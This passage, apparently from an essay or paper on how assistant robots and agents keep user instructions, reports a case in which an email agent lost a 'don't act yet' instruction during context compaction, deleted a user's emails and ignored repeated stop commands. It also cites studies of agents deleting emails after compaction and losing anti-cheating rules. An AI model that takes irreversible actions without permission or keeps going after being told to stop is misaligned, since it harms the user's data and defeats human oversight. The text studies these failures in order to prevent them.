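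This study concerned where things are, but the same thing can happen to an answer about what someone wants. Suppose a user has flu and says, "Leave my mug by the bed." If the robot stores "the mug belongs by the bed", it will annoy her when she is well. If it later replaces this with "the mug belongs on the windowsill", it will have to ask again the next time she has flu. Keeping her original words with the date and circumstances avoids both problems. This takes little space (the sightings in this study needed less than 75 kilobytes a day), but it also keeps more of her private life on record.

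### Forgetting as a safety problem

An assistant that forgets "don't throw that away" is dangerous because it may go on working as though it had permission, whereas forgetting where the mugs go is only a nuisance.

This seems to be what went wrong in February 2026, when the OpenClaw agent mentioned earlier deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. She had asked it only to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account on Willison's weblog. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, in a trial that Fortune (2026) reports had lasted for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces a long record of the work with a summary because the model can read only so much text at once. Yue said the summary left out her instruction.

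Yue told the agent to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. Fortune reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The explanation is Yue's own, and she wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

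An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes her explanation plausible. In 100 sessions, an agent was given a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction. It never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

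The agent used an open model from 2025, but the problem also occurs with newer models and in real work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has been building, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. The same is true in the kitchen, where a mug the user has asked the robot to keep looks exactly like one the robot hasn't dealt with yet.

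The losses add up because each summary builds on the last. In a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked for any constraints that should persist. Models varied a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

Wang and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. A small model copies any lasting instructions from each of the user's messages into a separate list, which the software adds to every summary. Across three kinds of conversation, the list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, while the summaries alone kept 1% to 12%. Stressing that an instruction was important helped much less.

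Even when an instruction survives compaction, the agent doesn't always obey it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. This is another reason to enforce the most important prohibitions in the surrounding software, where the model can't summarise or ignore them.

### Confirming, correcting and expiring answers

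The least disruptive time to settle what an answer covers is when the user gives it, since the robot has already interrupted her. It could reply, "I'll keep this mug and go on throwing out other chipped ones. Is that right?" She can then correct a bad rule before the robot acts on it. This works only if the robot states the rule in terms she would recognise, and plain-language rules like TidyBot's make that easier.

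Users also need to be able to correct the record later, and some participants in the EgoAsk study wanted to see what the robot had stored. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) proposes, as future work, that users approve each memory before an assistant keeps it, and can inspect, edit or delete it at any time. The system in the paper can't correct something it has stored by mistake. Approving every memory would also bring back the interruptions memory is supposed to prevent, and people may approve a long list of notes as carelessly as a long series of commands. It seems better to ask for approval only when a note would let the robot do something irreversible.

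A user might also delete the note about her grandmother because it is private, and accidentally delete the instruction to keep the mug along with it. The software could avoid this by storing the instruction separately from the reason for it.

How long an answer should last depends on what it allows the robot to do. Suppose an object the user called ordinary has a 0.1% chance each month of becoming special to her, perhaps because the friend who gave it to her has died. If the robot would throw the object away for good, it should ask again once the cumulative chance reaches 0.2%, which takes two months. If it would only move the object to a box in the garage, the limit from the earlier calculation is 10%, and her permission lasts almost nine years.

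Refusals shouldn't expire in the same way. "Don't throw that mug away" should hold until the user says otherwise. If the robot keeps protecting a mug she no longer cares about, she loses a little space on the windowsill, and she can throw the mug away herself. If the protection runs out while she still cares, the robot may throw the mug away, and she may not find out until she looks for it.
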